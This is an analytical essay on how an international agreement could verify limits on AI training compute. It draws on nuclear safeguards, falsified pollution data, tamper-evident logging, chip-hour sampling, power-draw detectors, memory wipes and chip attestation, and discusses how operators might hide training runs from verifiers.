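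### Borrowing the operator's instruments

In large automated plants, the IAEA sometimes wants to use measuring equipment that the operator owns or shares, because separate instruments cost more and expose technicians to more radiation. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) also lists the objections. An operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs, or sees its data directly, may find it easier to deceive the IAEA, and outsiders may doubt that its conclusions are independent.

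The Agency assumes a capable opponent, which Tolk and Zendel call the "National Level Threat". This opponent knows everything about the equipment except the passwords and secret keys, probably has a copy to practise on, and can make an exact replacement for any casing it damages. It can also change the measurement without touching the instrument, for instance by placing shielding or another radioactive source near the sample. According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), the opponent in the Agency's vulnerability studies is the facility operator, supported by the host nation.

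To use shared equipment under these assumptions, the Agency imposes conditions that leave the operator as owner in little more than name:

- The head of the Agency's safeguards department approves each arrangement, after specialists have looked for weaknesses in the system as the parties will actually use it.
- Inspectors check the equipment and seal it. The operator may touch it only when an inspector is present.
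- The Agency's staff maintain the critical parts and approve every software change.
- Sensors, and any cable that carries unsigned data, stay inside enclosures that show signs of tampering. An ordinary locked cabinet doesn't qualify.
- The equipment signs the data before they leave the enclosure.
- At least some of the data stay hidden from the operator until it has made its declaration.

The last condition is needed because measurements have errors. Suppose a container holds 100 kilograms of material and the inspectors' scale reads 99.2. An operator that knows the reading can declare 99.2 and take the other 0.8 without creating a discrepancy. An operator that has to declare first doesn't know whether the scale will read high or low. The same rule would suit computing, where the operator should submit its list of jobs before it sees the verifier's power readings.

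Where data are signed affects cost as well as security. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where long, unprotected cables ran from the sensors to the electronics that digitised their signals. Protecting the cables afterwards took several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit, with sealed junction boxes. Much of that conduit would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been near the sensors, because signed data can safely travel over ordinary cables. In at least one installation, signed data cross the host country's own network and are stored on its computers.

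A less drastic option is to copy the operator's signal. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sandia device that branches off the data from an operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible and sends inspectors an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy without disturbing the plant. Engineers have tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel site. The operator keeps its data and its instrument, so inspectors can trust the signal only from the branch onwards.

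Equipment that meets none of these conditions still has some use. Tolk and Zendel write that the Agency may take data from an operator's untrusted instruments as additional information, to check whether the data are consistent with the rest of its information. A supercomputing centre's telemetry currently belongs in this category.

Operators often find this insulting and ask why the Agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust operators want would let them alter the data. They add that without adequate safeguards, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the Agency's data or equipment.

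### Air pollution in China

China's air-quality records allow an unusually direct estimate of how often officials falsify measurements when they have both the motive and the means. The central government judged local officials partly by the pollution figures their own cities reported, then switched the cities to automatic monitoring on different dates.

Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied the switch to automatic monitoring in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). They ran 654 comparisons using a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after a cut-off date, in this case the day a city's monitoring became automatic. There is no reason to expect weather or industry to change abruptly on that day, so a sudden jump suggests a change in reporting. Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to ten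 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

A new instrument can read higher than an old one for innocent reasons, so the jump alone doesn't prove that officials had been lying. But the underreporting was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, which is hard to explain unless officials there had more to hide. The 35% figure is an average for one pollutant under one country's incentives, so it can't be used to estimate how often computing centres would cheat. But the case shows that false reporting can be widespread and go on for years while the published series looks unremarkable.

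Automation meant that local officials no longer handled the readings sent to the capital, but they could still reach the instrument. In February and March 2016, officials in the Chang'an district of Xi'an repeatedly entered a national monitoring station and stuffed cotton yarn into the air sampler. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as Guiding Case 104, a model for other courts. According to the court, the head of the district's station had kept a key to the building and memorised the computer's password, and colleagues deleted surveillance video to hide the tampering. The equipment accurately measured the air filtered through the yarn and sent hourly readings to the national centre in real time.

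Xi'an's intermediate court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system. Their decisive act was to put cotton yarn in the air sampler's pipe, and the courts treated the sampler as part of the system. This is also the right view for a verifier, because a signature protects a reading only from the sensor onwards. A signature would have correctly certified the Xi'an figures as authentic sensor readings, even though the air had been filtered through cotton before it was measured.

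The national centre caught the officials because a routine review found the station's figures conspicuously low. As with the seismic stations, the useful evidence was a judgement about what the reading should have been.

Verifiers can also supply a known input and check whether the equipment responds correctly. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, propose such a challenge-and-response test for arms control, which checks several hardware and software components of a measurement system at once. Releasing a known quantity of dust at the Xi'an inlet would probably have revealed the yarn. At a computing centre, a verifier could choose a node, ask the operator to run a program with a known power pattern on it, and check that the meter shows that pattern. A correct response is good evidence that the equipment was working properly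 during the test, but weaker evidence that it will still be doing so the following week.

### Where computing differs

Computing lacks most of what made the comparisons work, including an independent network of stations that observes the same event. An explosion shakes seismometers in other countries, and smog drifts across a whole city, but a job on 500 nodes leaves no trace at the computing centre next door. The verifier can at least check whether the totals agree by comparing a rack's meter with the building's electricity supply.

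A computing centre's instruments are also harder to isolate than a seismometer. A seismometer can keep working without anyone opening its borehole, but technicians replace failed nodes all the time, and many of a node's sensors sit on the same board as the processors they measure. Sealing those sensors under the IAEA's conditions would mean sealing the computer, so a foreign inspector would have to attend every repair. A meter outside the node is easier to enclose. Chips that sign statements about themselves are another possibility, but using them means trusting the chipmaker instead.

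The largest difference between monitoring a test ban and monitoring a limit on AI training is what the sensor measures. Seismometers record the shaking caused by the explosions that a test-ban treaty forbids. A limit on AI training would forbid a kind of calculation, but a power meter records only watts, and legal scientific simulation also draws a lot of power. Copos and Peisert's classifier doesn't solve this problem, because they did not design it to identify disguised programs.

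A sealed meter that signs its readings could verify the 640 watts in the entry about node 117 and, with a trustworthy clock, the time, but not the job number, 88412, because no sensor in the building measures whether a job is labelled correctly.

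## What tamper-evident logs prove

Anyone with root rights on the database server can change the label on the entry for job 88412 a week later. Cryptography is more useful against this kind of change than against false readings. It can't stop an operator from altering a file on its own disk, but it can make the file a tamper-evident log, in which anyone who received a short number before the change can detect it.

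### A chain of four records

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. In a chained log, each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the latest fingerprint depends on every record so far.

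This is easy to check by hand with a toy hash that adds each record to the previous fingerprint, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. Suppose four jobs used 16, 500, 41 and 7 nodes, the 500-node job was a secret training run, and h(0) is 0. On Monday night the operator sends the verifier only the last fingerprint, 096. On Thursday the operator changes the 500 to a 5.

| i | Original record | h(i) on Monday | Record after the edit | h(i) after the edit |
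| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 256 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 | 500 | 536 | 5 | 121 |
| 3 | 41 | 929 | 41 | 244 |
| 4 | 7 | 096 | 7 | 001 |

The operator can recompute every fingerprint after the edit, so the new chain is internally consistent. But a verifier who later receives the four records and recomputes the chain gets 001 instead of the original 096. If the operator had kept all the fingerprints on its own servers, the verifier could not have used the chain to detect the edit.

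The toy hash is too weak for real use, because the operator could also change the last record from 7 to 692 and the chain would still end in 096. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2^256 possible fingerprints, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same fingerprint as the first.

A fingerprint handed over in this way is a commitment. It fixes the data without disclosing them, which matters to a centre with confidential users. If the records are short enough to guess, the operator can add a random number to each before hashing it. The operator must also keep the data, because under Cankaya's design it fails the check if it cannot produce data matching a commitment, whether the data are altered or missing. An operator therefore cannot pass by claiming that a disk was lost, so even honest operators need good backups. The rule does not cover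 readings that went missing before the commitment.

### Finding one record among 80 million

To check one record in a chain, an auditor needs everything between that record and the latest fingerprint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this might take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen record in a log of 80 million records. The paper's design needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree.

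In a Merkle tree, the logging software hashes each record, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which specifies public logs of the certificates that identify websites, work through a tree with seven records. With the labels changed to show which records each fingerprint covers, it looks like this:

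```
                 root
              /        \
        F(1-4)          F(5-7)
        /    \          /    \
   F(1-2)  F(3-4)   F(5-6)   F7
    /  \    /  \     /  \
   F1  F2  F3  F4   F5  F6
```

Suppose the verifier holds the root and wants to check whether record 4 is in the log. The operator sends the record and three fingerprints: F3, F(1-2) and F(5-7). The verifier hashes the record to get F4, combines F3 and F4 to get F(3-4), combines F(1-2) and F(3-4) to get F(1-4), and then combines F(1-4) and F(5-7). If the result equals the root, record 4 is in the log.

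The same tree lets the operator prove that a later log extends an earlier one. When the log had four records, its root was F(1-4). A verifier who kept that value needs only F(5-7) to compute the new root and confirm that the first four records have the same fingerprints as before. An earlier log of three records takes four fingerprints to check, because it ends in the middle of a pair. For 80 million records, the proof has at most 28 fingerprints.

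Speed is not an obstacle either. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At one event per process, it would have needed about 22 minutes to log everything that SIREN collected from its twelve volunteers over three months.

A proof that one log extends another covers only the records' fingerprints. An operator can therefore edit a record on disk, leave its original fingerprint in the tree, and still pass every such proof. The verifier will find the mismatch only by requesting that record and comparing it with its fingerprint. If the verifier checks a random 1% of records, it has a 1% chance of finding a single edited record and about a 40% chance of finding at least one of fifty.

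Crosby and Wallach describe a way to search the log for particular records. Each branching point in the tree also stores a summary of the records below it, such as the largest bank transaction, and the hashes cover these summaries too. At a computing centre, the summary could be the largest number of nodes that any job used. The verifier could then ask for every job above 100 nodes, with proof that the operator had returned every such job in the log.

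### Keys that change after every entry

Much of the older research on secure logs is about intruders. Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version dates from 1998, applied their cryptographic methods to access logs on machines that somebody might break into. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give a full protocol. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A(0), and a trusted machine elsewhere has a copy. For entry j, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses the key A(j) to compute an authentication code for the chain's latest value. It then computes the next key and erases the old one. Leaving out a fixed label that goes into the hash, the rule is

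A(j+1) = H(A(j))

Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds A(1001) in memory but cannot recover any earlier key. He can delete old entries but not replace them with valid ones. The trusted machine can derive every key from A(0), so it will detect the damage the next time the two machines communicate.

Forward integrity means that log entries made before an attacker takes over a machine stay protected afterwards. It would suit a centre worried about intrusions like those of 2020, but it doesn't protect later entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that after the takeover the machine will write whatever the attacker wants, and in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) they again promise to protect only the earlier entries.

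An operator that means to cheat from the start controls the logging machine before the first entry exists, so t is zero. It can copy A(0), derive every later key just as the trusted machine does, and rewrite the whole log with valid codes. The protocol relies on the logging machine to erase its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey call that machine untrusted but add that it "isn't generally expected to be compromised".

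An operator might instead run an honest centre for two years before its government orders it to cheat. Forward integrity would then protect the logs from the first two years, provided the machine had erased its old keys. But the verifier wouldn't know when the order came, a problem Crosby and Wallach note in their conference slides. If the machine sent its authentication codes to the verifier as it produced them, the operator couldn't replace them, but the protection would then come from the early delivery, and the changing keys would add little.

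### Four ways to hide a training run

Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start, which is closer to the verifier's problem. But they trust the "clients", the programs or people that submit events, to behave correctly when submitting them, and they accept that a malicious client could insert garbage. At a computing centre, the clients are mainly the scheduler and the monitoring software, which the operator also runs.

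Suppose the operator sends the verifier a new root every midnight, and the secret job occupies 500 nodes from nine to five on Monday. The operator has four ways to hide it:

| What the operator does | When | Does the verifier notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes a true entry to "5 nodes, protein simulation" | Thursday | Yes, if it opens that entry |
| Makes the same change | Monday, 6 p.m. | No |
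| Logs the job as a protein simulation from the start | Monday, 9 a.m. | No |
| Takes the nodes out of the scheduler, so that no entry exists | Before Monday, 9 a.m. | No |

The two edits are identical apart from the day. A verifier should ask for a commitment every minute, which would cut the time available for the second trick from hours to seconds and take almost no extra resources. But frequent commitments mainly stop an operator that decides to change an entry after recording it. An operator that planned the run knew on Sunday that it would need a false entry, so it can record one at nine o'clock, just as it could falsify a sensor reading or keep the job out of the records altogether.

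Tamper-evident logs also need dates that the operator cannot choose. In Cankaya's design, both sides record when each fingerprint arrives, which shows that the data existed by then. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing a fingerprint after every round in something like a newspaper. If a record is missing from Monday's published tree but present in Tuesday's, it must have entered the log between the two. If an agreement required centres to log each job within an hour, the operator would have to explain a Monday job that first appeared on Wednesday.

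Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach insist that every commitment must have some chance of being audited, because an operator that knows nobody will examine a particular commitment can freely tamper with the records it covers.

### Two readers, two logs

An operator can also keep two logs. Suppose two foreign governments share verification, and one learns from an informant that 500 nodes were busy on Monday. The operator shows that government a log in which those nodes ran a large climate simulation, and shows the other a log in which they were idle. Each log has a valid tree and correctly extends its own earlier versions, so neither government can find a fault from its own log alone.

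Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the audits they describe can miss a log that shows different versions to different readers. They therefore say each log has to be treated as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedies outside their specification.

Readers can detect whether the operator has shown them different histories by comparing the roots they received. If two readers hold roots for logs of the same length, they check whether the roots match. If one root is newer, they can ask the operator to prove that the newer log extends the older one, which it cannot do if the histories differ. Crosby and Wallach have the operator sign every root, so in a dispute between governments, two different signed roots for the same length of log are evidence that a third country can check for itself. The operator could still claim that its signing key was stolen. If the operator has to publish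 every root where all readers will see the same one, the readers don't need to contact each other.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two logging machines exchange their latest fingerprints, and each writes the other's into its own log. If someone later rewrites the earlier entries in one log, they no longer match the fingerprint stored in the other. Under a treaty, computing centres in different countries could do the same every hour. Exchanges among centres that all answer to one government would add much less, since that government could order them to rewrite their logs together.

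A tamper-evident log does not help if the operator shows everyone the same false log. Comparing what different readers were shown also requires at least one honest reader. Crosby and Wallach state this assumption explicitly, and a treaty with several mutually suspicious members could probably satisfy it.

### Binding the operator to one story

The table of four cases arguably understates the value of logs. With nightly commitments, an operator that lies has to settle on its false record by midnight, before it knows what evidence the verifier will obtain. Suppose it records the 500 nodes as idle, and six months later the electricity company's figures show that the building was drawing far more power than the recorded jobs could explain. Without commitments, the operator could add a plausible simulation job to the old log before handing it over, but with them the change would be detectable.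 Nuclear inspectors gain the same advantage when they make a plant declare its material before it sees their measurements.

I think this objection is largely right.

An operator that cheats also risks being caught for as long as the data exist. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old committed data with newer software, so the operator would have to anticipate which patterns future analysts will look for. A covert adversary may find that risk too high.

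But the evidence that contradicts a false entry has to come from outside the log. In the example, the electricity company's figures exposed the lie because the operator had lied carelessly. A better prepared operator would record a protein simulation on 500 nodes for the right eight hours, and the electricity figures would fit the false entry as well as the true one. To expose that lie, the verifier needs evidence of what those nodes were computing, from a source that the operator does not control and cannot predict.

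The entry must also be specific enough that later evidence could contradict it. An entry that gives only a user number, 500 nodes and the program name a.out is compatible with almost anything the verifier might later learn. An agreement could require each entry to include fingerprints of the program file, its input data and its results, and require the operator to produce those files on request. This would commit the operator to a particular calculation, which somebody else could repeat.

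## Work that never enters the record

A verifier can't repeat a calculation that the operator never logged. The verifier can check whether a record has been altered by comparing it with a fingerprint received earlier. Proving that the log is complete is harder, because the verifier has to know how many entries there should be and can't learn that from the log. If a machine ran 1,001 jobs and the operator accurately logged 1,000 of them, the log would look the same as if the machine had run only 1,000.

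Each chip's declared hours of work, idle time and repairs must add up to 24 a day, which gives a verifier a total to check the operator's records against. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the idea to an organisation that uses many AI chips for simulations, which could combine verified receipts for a month's jobs into one receipt showing that the chips did no AI work.

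### Where the missing work can be

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four subgoals. The first two are to check whether declared work produced what the operator claims (1A) and whether it followed the rules (1B). The other two are to detect undeclared work, by checking whether the use of known data centres is fully accounted for (2A) and whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips (2B).

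Taking 500 declared nodes out of the scheduler falls under 2A. The verifier knows that the chips exist, so the operator has to account for their hours. An operator could also install undeclared chips in a declared building. The declared chips' hours would then add up, but the total would omit the undeclared chips' work. This also falls under 2A because the building is known, but the verifier has to find hardware, not just missing hours. A site that the state never declares falls under 2B, and every check inside the declared centres can succeed without revealing it.

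Most technical proposals deal with only part of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design for network taps, places 2B outside its scope. The data that cloud companies already collect don't cover the rest either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies incompleteness as their main limitation, because each company covers only its own machines and nobody's figures include chips that organisations run on their own premises.

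### Accounting for 21.6 million chip-hours

Suppose an operator declares a machine with 10,000 AI chips. Over 90 days it offers

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and real programs achieve 40% of that, the machine can perform

21.6 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

An operator that hides 10% of the machine's time conceals about 3.1 × 10^24 operations. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about a third of the machine's time, or the whole machine for 29 days.

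If the agreement forbids runs of 10^25 operations, hiding 10% of the centre's computing for one quarter is not enough to break it. But an operator that hides 10% every quarter reaches 10^25 operations in about nine and a half months. The verifier should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from one quarter to the next.

The operator can also understate the 40% figure. If it claims that its programs achieve only 30% utilisation, it can finish the declared work in three quarters of the time it books. The record then shows a job for every chip-hour, but the operator still has room for about 7.8 × 10^24 hidden operations. To catch this, the verifier has to know how long each declared job should take. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the best utilisation that a given AI workload can achieve.

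### Choosing what to check

A verifier that can't examine every hour has to take a sample. If it draws the sample from the operator's job list, it will never draw a job that the operator left off. It could examine every job on the list, find them all accurately reported, and still miss a secret training run.

It should draw from the chip-hours instead. The verifier picks, say, chip 7,214 at three in the morning on 12 May and asks what the chip was doing. The operator has to name a job, or say that the chip was idle or under repair, and the verifier can test that answer. If a fraction f of the chip-hours is hidden and the verifier makes n independent, unpredictable checks, the probability that at least one lands on a hidden hour is

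1 − (1 − f)^n

For the machine with 10,000 chips, this gives:

| Hidden share of chip-hours | Hidden operations in 90 days | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 10^25 | 8 |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 29 |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 3,000 |

Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the machine, so 300 would work as well for a million chips as for 10,000. Large violations are also the easiest to find.

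All of this assumes that each check exposes what it lands on. If a check does so only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − df)^n. If f is 1% and d is one half, 300 checks have a 78% chance of success instead of 95%, and if d is zero, the chance is zero however many checks are made.

Later checks are likely to have a low d, because if the operator says that chip 7,214 was idle on 12 May, there is no result to reproduce. The verifier has to check unannounced during the hour itself or use a record its own equipment made at the time. The list of chips also has to come from a source other than the operator, because the formula covers only hours on chips that the verifier knows about.

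### Counting chips and finding sites

The simplest way to make that list is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest having them count the chips in data centres and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips don't leave. Governments could start this without new technology if they let the inspectors in.

A count covers only the rooms that inspectors entered, so they should also compare the building with its plans and work out how many chips its power supply and cooling could support. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts. If a centre declares 10,000 chips but has power and cooling for 20 megawatts, it could run another 10,000, and the operator should explain the spare capacity. The reason may be innocent, such as a planned expansion. Design inspection works best during construction, before anyone can cover a storey with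 earth, as happened at the site near Yongbyon.

Undeclared sites are harder to find, and the proposals differ on how much harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a fairly optimistic case that satellites can see large data centres, that probably none of these runs on buried transmission lines today, and that inspectors can visit any facility with unusually high power use. *How to Catch a GPU* presents detection as harder. It cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, so a load of that size does not identify an AI site. Smaller sites are also hard to distinguish from hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. A state can generate the power off the grid, and a verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation to get grid data.

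These views are compatible if the optimism applies to very large sites. For a site with a few thousand chips, satellite images and electricity data will probably leave too many candidates to inspect.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips. Few companies make them, so a verifier could count chips as they leave the factory and look for any that never arrive at a declared site. Tracking chips also works better when training is spread over many small sites, which together can act as one large data centre. But it requires governments to prevent smuggling, and a reliable inventory of the chips that exist when monitoring begins. If a state stockpiled chips before then and left them out of its first declaration, the factory counts would not reveal them.

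### What an electricity meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier's own meter on the power supply gives a total that the operator can't edit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work such a meter can exclude. They divide the energy E that a machine uses into three parts:

E = (r_dec × C_dec) + (r_cov × C_cov) + E_0

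C_dec and C_cov are the numbers of declared and covert operations, r_dec and r_cov are the energy that one operation of each kind uses, and E_0 is the energy used by everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows E and has the operator's figure for C_dec. If it also knew r_dec, r_cov and E_0, it could solve for C_cov.

But the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers the chip is multiplying. An honest operator's work might use 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the verifier has to accept an energy total based on that figure. An operator whose declared work uses only 1.10 can use the difference for hidden work.

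Hidden work also needs free time on the chips. A machine filled with declared work leaves none, and a nearly idle machine has little declared energy use to mask hidden work. The worst case is in between, when declared work takes up about 42% of capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's peak capacity for declared work. In the worst case the bound is 1.16. It can exceed one because hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The bound assumes that the conditions most favourable to cheating all occur together, which they might not. The researchers also constructed a schedule that hides work equal to at least 0.41 of that peak capacity while matching the expected energy. If the verifier has extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the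 observed operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059 in the most restrictive case.

The machine in the example has a peak capacity of about 7.8 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. If those fractions applied to it, 0.41 would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations and 0.059 would be 4.6 × 10^24. The meter alone could then miss a forbidden run of 10^25 operations, but the meter with all the restrictions could rule one out over the 90 days. These numbers are rough because the measurements came from the A100's own energy counter instead of an external meter, and because the calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, which no meter can confirm.

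### Training has a rhythm

A meter can also provide some evidence about the kind of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts, and that needs only two readings a second. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method distinguished at least 96% of undisguised training runs from inference, the everyday use of a finished model.

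They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this variation. In small-scale experiments, training with it also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

The method looks promising for a sensor that an inspector could clamp onto a cable, but all the power data came from a simulation. It detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other programs with a similar cycle also trigger it. A centre whose users mostly run scientific simulations might produce many more false alarms than one that serves chatbots.

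A verifier with a sensor on each chip can compare the chip's behaviour with its declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and, unlike Copos and Peisert, tested several ways of disguising undeclared work. The detector learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest operation.

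A detector this good would bring d close to one, but the reference recordings are a weak point because the verifier makes them on the operator's chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one disguised run completely. The failure was hard to notice because the detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. In the sampling formula, d had dropped to zero for this disguise but appeared to be near one. The experiment used a single chip and a very small AI model, and it didn't include an operator that adjusts its disguise to the detector.

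### Leaving no room in memory

A training run has to keep its model and intermediate results in memory. If a verifier could fill a machine's memory with random numbers and confirm that they were all still there, no secret job could be using that space. The verifier checks this with a memory challenge, asking for the contents of randomly chosen locations and timing the answers.

The timing matters because the operator could keep the random numbers on another server and fetch them when asked. Cankaya gives these approximate figures:

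| Where the answer comes from | Time to read it |
| --- | --- |
| The server's own memory | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds |
| A very fast solid-state disk | 3,000 to 6,000 nanoseconds |

On a well-tuned connection, random delays are tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the extra time for a remote answer should stand out. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing probe on the network distinguished one server's memory from another's. Most related methods put the probe very close to the memory, which could require one probe per server.

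Early tests have focused on the filling step, known as a memory wipe. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Sending random numbers to a full rack of servers would take two to three hours over an ordinary 400-gigabit link, so the server generates them from a short seed, using a hash function to compute each number from earlier ones. The verifier asks only for numbers that take a long time to recompute. Under the test's assumptions, a cheating server could compute 40,900 hashes before the deadline but would need at least 65,536 to replace a discarded number.

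The team first erased a disk attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and estimated that wiping the memory of one GB200 compute tray, a newer and larger unit, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The test disk had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

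These tests assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which is short enough to prevent recomputation but long enough to fetch data from a neighbouring server hundreds of times. The verifier would therefore have to set a much shorter deadline, disconnect the servers, or wipe them all at once. samdorey notes that a simultaneous wipe has to include every device that could hold the data, and network switches have memory too. The small part of each machine that holds the operating system and drivers can't be wiped.

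A wipe proves that the memory was full at one moment. An unpolished research note, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, sketches a way to prove that a chip stays idle by sending it new queries about its full memory in quick succession. Its author has not tested the scheme on an H100 and thinks the note probably contains major errors. The author also concedes that checking whether the chips are hot is a good way to confirm that they are idle.

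Wipes may be more useful for interrupting a long training run. If the verifier wiped the example machine every week, a secret run would have to start again each time and could reach only about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, even with all 10,000 chips. At 43 minutes a week, the wipes would take less than half a percent of the machine's time. But the run could resume from a copy on a disk, so the verifier would have to wipe the disks as well, and spending a day on that each week would take 14% of the machine's time. The verifier would also have to limit unexplained output, or the operator could send the half-trained model elsewhere before the wipe and bring it back afterwards.

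### Gaps in time

Counts, meters and wipes lose much of their value if the verifier stops watching for a month. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken account of where material is and what has happened to it. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that inspectors lose this continuity when an interruption is so long that they can no longer verify the material's movement, storage or condition.

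Iran's nuclear programme shows how such gaps build up. In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal and withheld the recordings from the IAEA's cameras. In June 2022 it had many of the cameras removed. The IAEA could still inspect declared uranium, but it lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran was making. A later count of the centrifuges at declared plants could not show whether others had gone elsewhere.

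The gap extended to the uranium itself after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. It can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of that uranium, or the location of about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. In September, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

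One plant has never been inspected. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. The Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

As Libnanews notes, none of this proves that Iran diverted anything. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while it's under threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. States that host AI chips may raise a similar objection, since a verified list of chip locations could also be used to choose targets.

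If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the old figures, but a finished computation leaves no material to weigh. A verifier can handle a monitoring gap by counting every unmonitored chip-hour as unexplained, unless independent evidence shows that the chips were off. This rule gives both sides a reason to install backup sensors and repair them quickly, without implying that the operator cheated. On the example machine, a complete gap of 29 days would use up the whole margin. The verifier would then have to report, as the IAEA did about Iran's uranium, that it is "not able to conclude" that no violation took place.

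## Attestation by the chip

An operator with root access can alter almost any record its machines make, but current AI chips can produce one that root access is not supposed to be able to alter. This record, called an attestation, is a signed statement that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. Chipmakers offer attestation mainly to cloud customers, who send confidential data to machines they will never see.

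Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that prevents even the machine's administrator from reading or changing a program's memory. Vendors sell this as confidential computing. A remote customer can't see whether a machine has such an environment or only runs software that imitates one, so the chip has to prove that the environment is real before the customer sends anything secret.

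### From the factory to the signature

Suppose that chip 7,214 of the example machine is an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, and the verifier wants a statement from it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and a longer company white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describe most of the process:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the chip. Software, firmware and the host computer never see this key.
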